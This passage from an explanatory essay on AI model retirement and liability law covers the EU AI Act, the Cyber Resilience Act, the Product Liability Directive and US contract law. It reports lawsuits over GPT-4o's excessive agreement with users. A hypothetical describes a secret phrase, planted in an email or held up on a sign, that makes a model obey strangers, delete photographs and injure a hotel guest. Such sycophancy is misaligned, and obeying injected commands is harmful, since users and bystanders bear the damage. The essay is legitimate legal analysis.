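Providers can also argue that an old model is more dangerous than its replacement. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) lists eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's excessive agreement with users contributed to suicides and mental health crises. A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence that the model was unsafe, because it had pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. But people also campaign to save things that are good for them, so the campaign alone cannot show that the model was harmful.

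OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in its January announcement, and it kept fixed versions of GPT-4o available to developers after removing the model from ChatGPT. If it had thought the model too dangerous to run at all, it would presumably have shut down every version at once, though it may have considered the developer versions, or developers' uses of them, less risky.

OpenAI had already tried a narrower measure. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Many users objected that they were no longer talking to the model they had selected. A host can make an old model safer this way, but each intervention takes away some of the experience people wanted to keep.

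Publishing GPT-4o's weights would end OpenAI's control over the model. The coalition calling for this argues that OpenAI's own 2024 assessment rated the model a low risk for hacking, biological weapons and autonomous action. That assessment provides little information about the emotional dependence described in the lawsuits. A developer can instead keep a retired model on its own servers for people who ask for it, as Anthropic does with Opus 3. The developer can then add safeguards later, for as long as it is willing to pay for the service.

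## Does the law put duties on whoever keeps control?

Embodied, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how long to support their products and how to end that support. A fourth view, besides the cases for hosting, selling and releasing AI, is that the law should settle these matters. A company could rent, sell or publish its system, but would have the same duties to repair, recall and support it in each case.

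A faulty AI system can hurt people who never dealt with its supplier. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has no say in whether the maker leased or sold it, and no contract to rely on. If a company's duties depended on the form of the deal, it could also avoid the expensive ones by rewriting the contract. The judges in *UsedSoft* rejected a similar tactic when they refused to let suppliers turn a sale into a licence by renaming it. A Green member of the European Parliament argued for legal duties more bluntly in October 2026: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

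But a charger usually has one maker, while several companies may have altered an AI model before it does any harm. A developer that releases open weights also couldn't meet identical duties, since nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied. Many people who want legal duties therefore prefer to hold each company or person responsible only for what they control.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in his essay *Responsibility follows control* that each party should be responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing a model and deciding to release it, and hosting sites for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the AI may do, and users for deliberate misuse. If an AI agent proposes deleting an article from a website, for example, the website's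 software determines whether the agent can delete it and whether anyone can restore it. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars have separate duties.

Three European laws base duties partly on who keeps control. The AI Act covers correction and recall, the Cyber Resilience Act covers security updates, and the new Product Liability Directive covers compensation.

### The AI Act

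The EU AI Act's general duty to correct faults applies to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A company that supplies a system free of charge can still be its provider.

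The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under *Article 79*, a national authority that finds that a dangerous system breaks the Act must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Until the high-risk rules apply, authorities can use this power mainly against systems that break the Act's bans or its transparency rules.

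The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as Claude or Kimi. *Article 93* lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can evaluate the model through its programming interface or source code, under *Article 92*. It can also accept binding promises from the developer in place of a request.

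The Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is less clear what recalling a model would involve. That definition depends on what a measure aims to do, whether or not it succeeds. If the definition applied to models too, the developer of an open-weight model might satisfy it by asking hosting sites and known users to delete their copies, even if thousands of copies kept running.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the Act's exemptions for open source. The broadest, in Article 2(12), exempts open-source AI systems unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. *Article 53* exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These developers must still have a copyright policy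 and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify for the Article 53 exemption, developers must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Qwen models with open-source licences should meet this condition, but Llama's restrictions on use probably rule it out. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers arising from the most advanced abilities. Developers of these models must assess and reduce those dangers whether they host the model or publish it.

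Under the Act's newest ban, a developer's duties vary with how much control it keeps. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not supply AI that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has adequate safeguards. The preamble to the amending regulation suggests that a company with "effective control", for example through a website, could follow up cases of misuse. According to the preamble, the corrections expected of a developer when people get round the safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, including as open source.

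A developer of open weights may therefore have less to do after release, but still needs reasonable safeguards beforehand, which could include removing harmful images from the training data. The ban on supply does not cover a general image model that produces such images only after significant technical modification, so the developer may not be responsible for what someone does after retraining it.

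### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software, from baby monitors to phone apps. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to the compliance guide *Provide security updates throughout the support period*. Where automatic updates are suitable, products should install them by default, but owners can opt out.

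Manufacturers already have to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send a first warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

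The Cyber Resilience Act covers only security faults. It requires the maker to patch a flaw that lets a stranger take over a robot, but ordinary product safety law covers a flaw that merely makes the robot misjudge the width of a doorway.

Stand-alone cloud services fall under a separate cybersecurity directive. But the Cyber Resilience Act covers a manufacturer's servers if its product needs them to work. The preamble's example is a phone app that depends on its maker's programming interface. The Act might therefore cover a chatbot when someone uses it through the developer's own app but not when they open it in a browser.

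A minimum support period would not necessarily keep a robot like Moxie working. Under the Act, a maker that goes out of business and can no longer comply must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, users, but nobody else has to take over the updates.

Open-source software falls outside the Act if its maker does not make money from it. Using free software to attract customers to a paid platform can count as making money, so it is uncertain whether the Act covers the Qwen models that Alibaba gives away, since Alibaba also sells access to them. It is also doubtful whether weights alone are software, because the Act defines software as computer code. Organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties.

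### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, even if customers use it as a cloud service, and AI developers count as manufacturers.

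Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and this was within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, the ability to supply updates counts as control.

The directive can make a manufacturer liable for failing to issue updates, though it doesn't itself require anyone to issue them. If a carmaker could have sent a safety patch over the air and did not, it can't defend itself by arguing that attackers discovered the weakness years after the sale. But if it supplied the patch and the owner didn't install it, the carmaker may have a defence.

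The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only people can claim, not companies. The directive does not cover financial loss on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

It may also be hard to claim compensation for bad advice. In 2021 the CJEU considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble says information is not a product. A court could treat a chatbot's dangerous answer as information, like the column, or as a malfunction of the software.

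The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue people whose negligence with AI caused harm, but later withdrew it. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. Parliament was still divided in October over whether to try again.

Directives also need national laws to put them into effect. As of 4 December 2026, Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People in Austria hurt by defective software may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

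Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software. Heise's *Software providers beware* notes that the scope of the exemption is disputed.

### American contracts

European manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude liability under the directive, whereas American law gives software suppliers much more freedom. Under the sales law of most states, a seller can disclaim the usual promise that its goods are fit for ordinary use, if the contract does so clearly. It can also limit the damages a customer can claim.

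In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a builder used software with a bug and bid $1.95 million too little for work on a hospital. The supplier had already sent a corrected version to some other customers. Washington State's supreme court still enforced a licence term that limited the builder's claim to the price of the software.

Such clauses offer much less protection when someone is hurt. American courts are suspicious of terms that limit liability for injuries from consumer goods, and a bystander has not agreed to any terms. But anyone bringing a product liability claim must first persuade the court that the software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had killed himself pursue claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI. Other courts have treated software as a service or information.

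American regulators can order recalls of cars and medical devices, but no agency has a general power to recall faulty software. The government used export controls against Fable 5, but such controls don't require a developer to repair or support its products.

### Duties under each arrangement

The table shows the main European duties once all three laws fully apply. It assumes that the system is high-risk in the AI Act column and that the supplier is a business, except in the last row.

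| Arrangement | Correct or recall it under the AI Act | Supply security updates | Pay for injuries from defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | If a product, such as the developer's own app, depends on it | Yes |
| Leased machine | Yes, or under machinery law | Yes | Yes, including for safety updates the maker could have supplied |
| Installed copy under licence | Yes | Yes, although it is uncertain whether weights alone are software | Yes, including for safety updates the developer could have supplied |
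| Sold product with an update channel | Yes, or under machinery law | Yes | Yes, including for safety updates the maker could have supplied |
| Open-weight model, free and non-commercial | Only if the developer supplies it as a high-risk system | No, apart from lighter duties for some organisations | No, but a company that sells a product containing it is liable |

### The same fault in three products

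Suppose that in 2029 someone discovers a secret phrase that makes a model obey any command, even from a stranger. The developer hosts the model as an assistant that manages people's private files. A robot maker has built the same model into a machine that carries hotel guests' luggage. Another developer has published, for no commercial purpose, a free model with the same fault.

If a stranger puts the phrase in an email, and the hosted assistant reads it and permanently deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim from the developer for the lost data, whatever the terms of service say. They may not get much, because family photographs have little market value and national law determines whether the family can claim for distress. If they used the developer's own app, the Cyber Resilience Act probably also requires the developer to fix the flaw. The AI Act adds little, because a personal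 file assistant is not normally a high-risk system.

At the hotel, someone holds up a sign showing the phrase, and the robot runs into a guest and breaks her leg. She can claim from the robot's maker, even though she bought nothing from it, and from the company that supplied the faulty model as a component. The maker must report the attack and provide a free security patch during the support period. If the hotel had refused an earlier patch, the maker might escape liability, and the guest would have to sue the hotel for negligence.

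The robot's AI safety rules will come mainly from machinery law, because the July amendments took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

A hobbyist who runs the free model at home loses his photographs in the same way as the family. He has no claim against the developer under the directive, and neither the directive nor the Cyber Resilience Act requires the developer to send him a patch. If he had instead bought a file manager built on that model, he could claim from the company that sold it. That company would also have to fix the flaw, perhaps by adding a classifier that blocks the phrase, even if it couldn't retrain the weights.

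### Does liability reward giving up control?

The hobbyist's case illustrates an objection to tying liability to control. If a company is liable because it can update a product, it may prefer a product it cannot update.

Suppose a robot maker expects attackers to find new weaknesses in its robots after it sells them. Without patches, the attacks would injure people and cause €3 million of harm. Patching would cost the maker €1 million and prevent 80% of the harm, leaving it to pay €600,000 in compensation.

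| Maker's choice | Maker pays | Injured people bear | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the update channel and patch | €1.6 million | Nothing | €1.6 million |
| Keep the update channel but don't patch | €3 million | Nothing | €3 million |
| Remove the update channel and escape liability | Nothing | €3 million | €3 million |
| Remove the update channel but remain liable | €3 million | Nothing | €3 million |

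If removing the channel let the maker escape liability, the maker would save €1.6 million, but the total cost would rise by €1.4 million.

For a product like the robot, European law largely prevents this. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to be able to fix security flaws, and the directive lets courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A maker that removed the update channel would therefore probably remain liable, and would do better to keep the channel and send patches.

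The objection is harder to answer for open weights, because the law does not require a non-commercial developer to keep any control. Buytaert's essay suggests one reply, that the developer fully controls the decision to publish a model. The law can therefore require tests before release and hold the developer responsible for skipping them. Such a rule would have covered the test Microsoft omitted for WizardLM-2, but it would not cover a fault that careful testing fails to find.

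Another reply is that a company would have to give up too much income to qualify for the exemptions. Liability probably isn't the main reason companies choose between open and closed models. Meta moved from open weights towards hosting in 2026, even though the new directive was about to make hosts strictly liable for defects. But if courts decide that a free download is non-commercial even when its developer sells hosting for the same model, a company could earn money from its paying customers without being liable to anyone else.

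Making developers liable for every copy of an open model would remove the advantage of giving up control, but it might also stop them from publishing useful models. Buytaert thinks governments should block a release only if the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He doubts a ban achieves much if people can get the same model from another country.

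The AI Act contains similar incentives. If another company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 makes that company the provider. The original developer must share documents and known faults with the new provider, unless it clearly prohibited such a change. A sentence in the terms of use could relieve the developer of this duty, even though it probably knows most about the model's weaknesses.

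High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but also gives them a reason to put off a major redesign that would make a product safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Liability can also encourage companies to keep more control than customers want. A robot maker that must pay for injuries may insist on automatic updates, refuse to support old versions and discourage independent repairs. EUbusiness notes that a business that modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable for it. This rule protects the original maker from paying for someone else's bad repair, but the risk may deter small repair shops from changing a robot's software.
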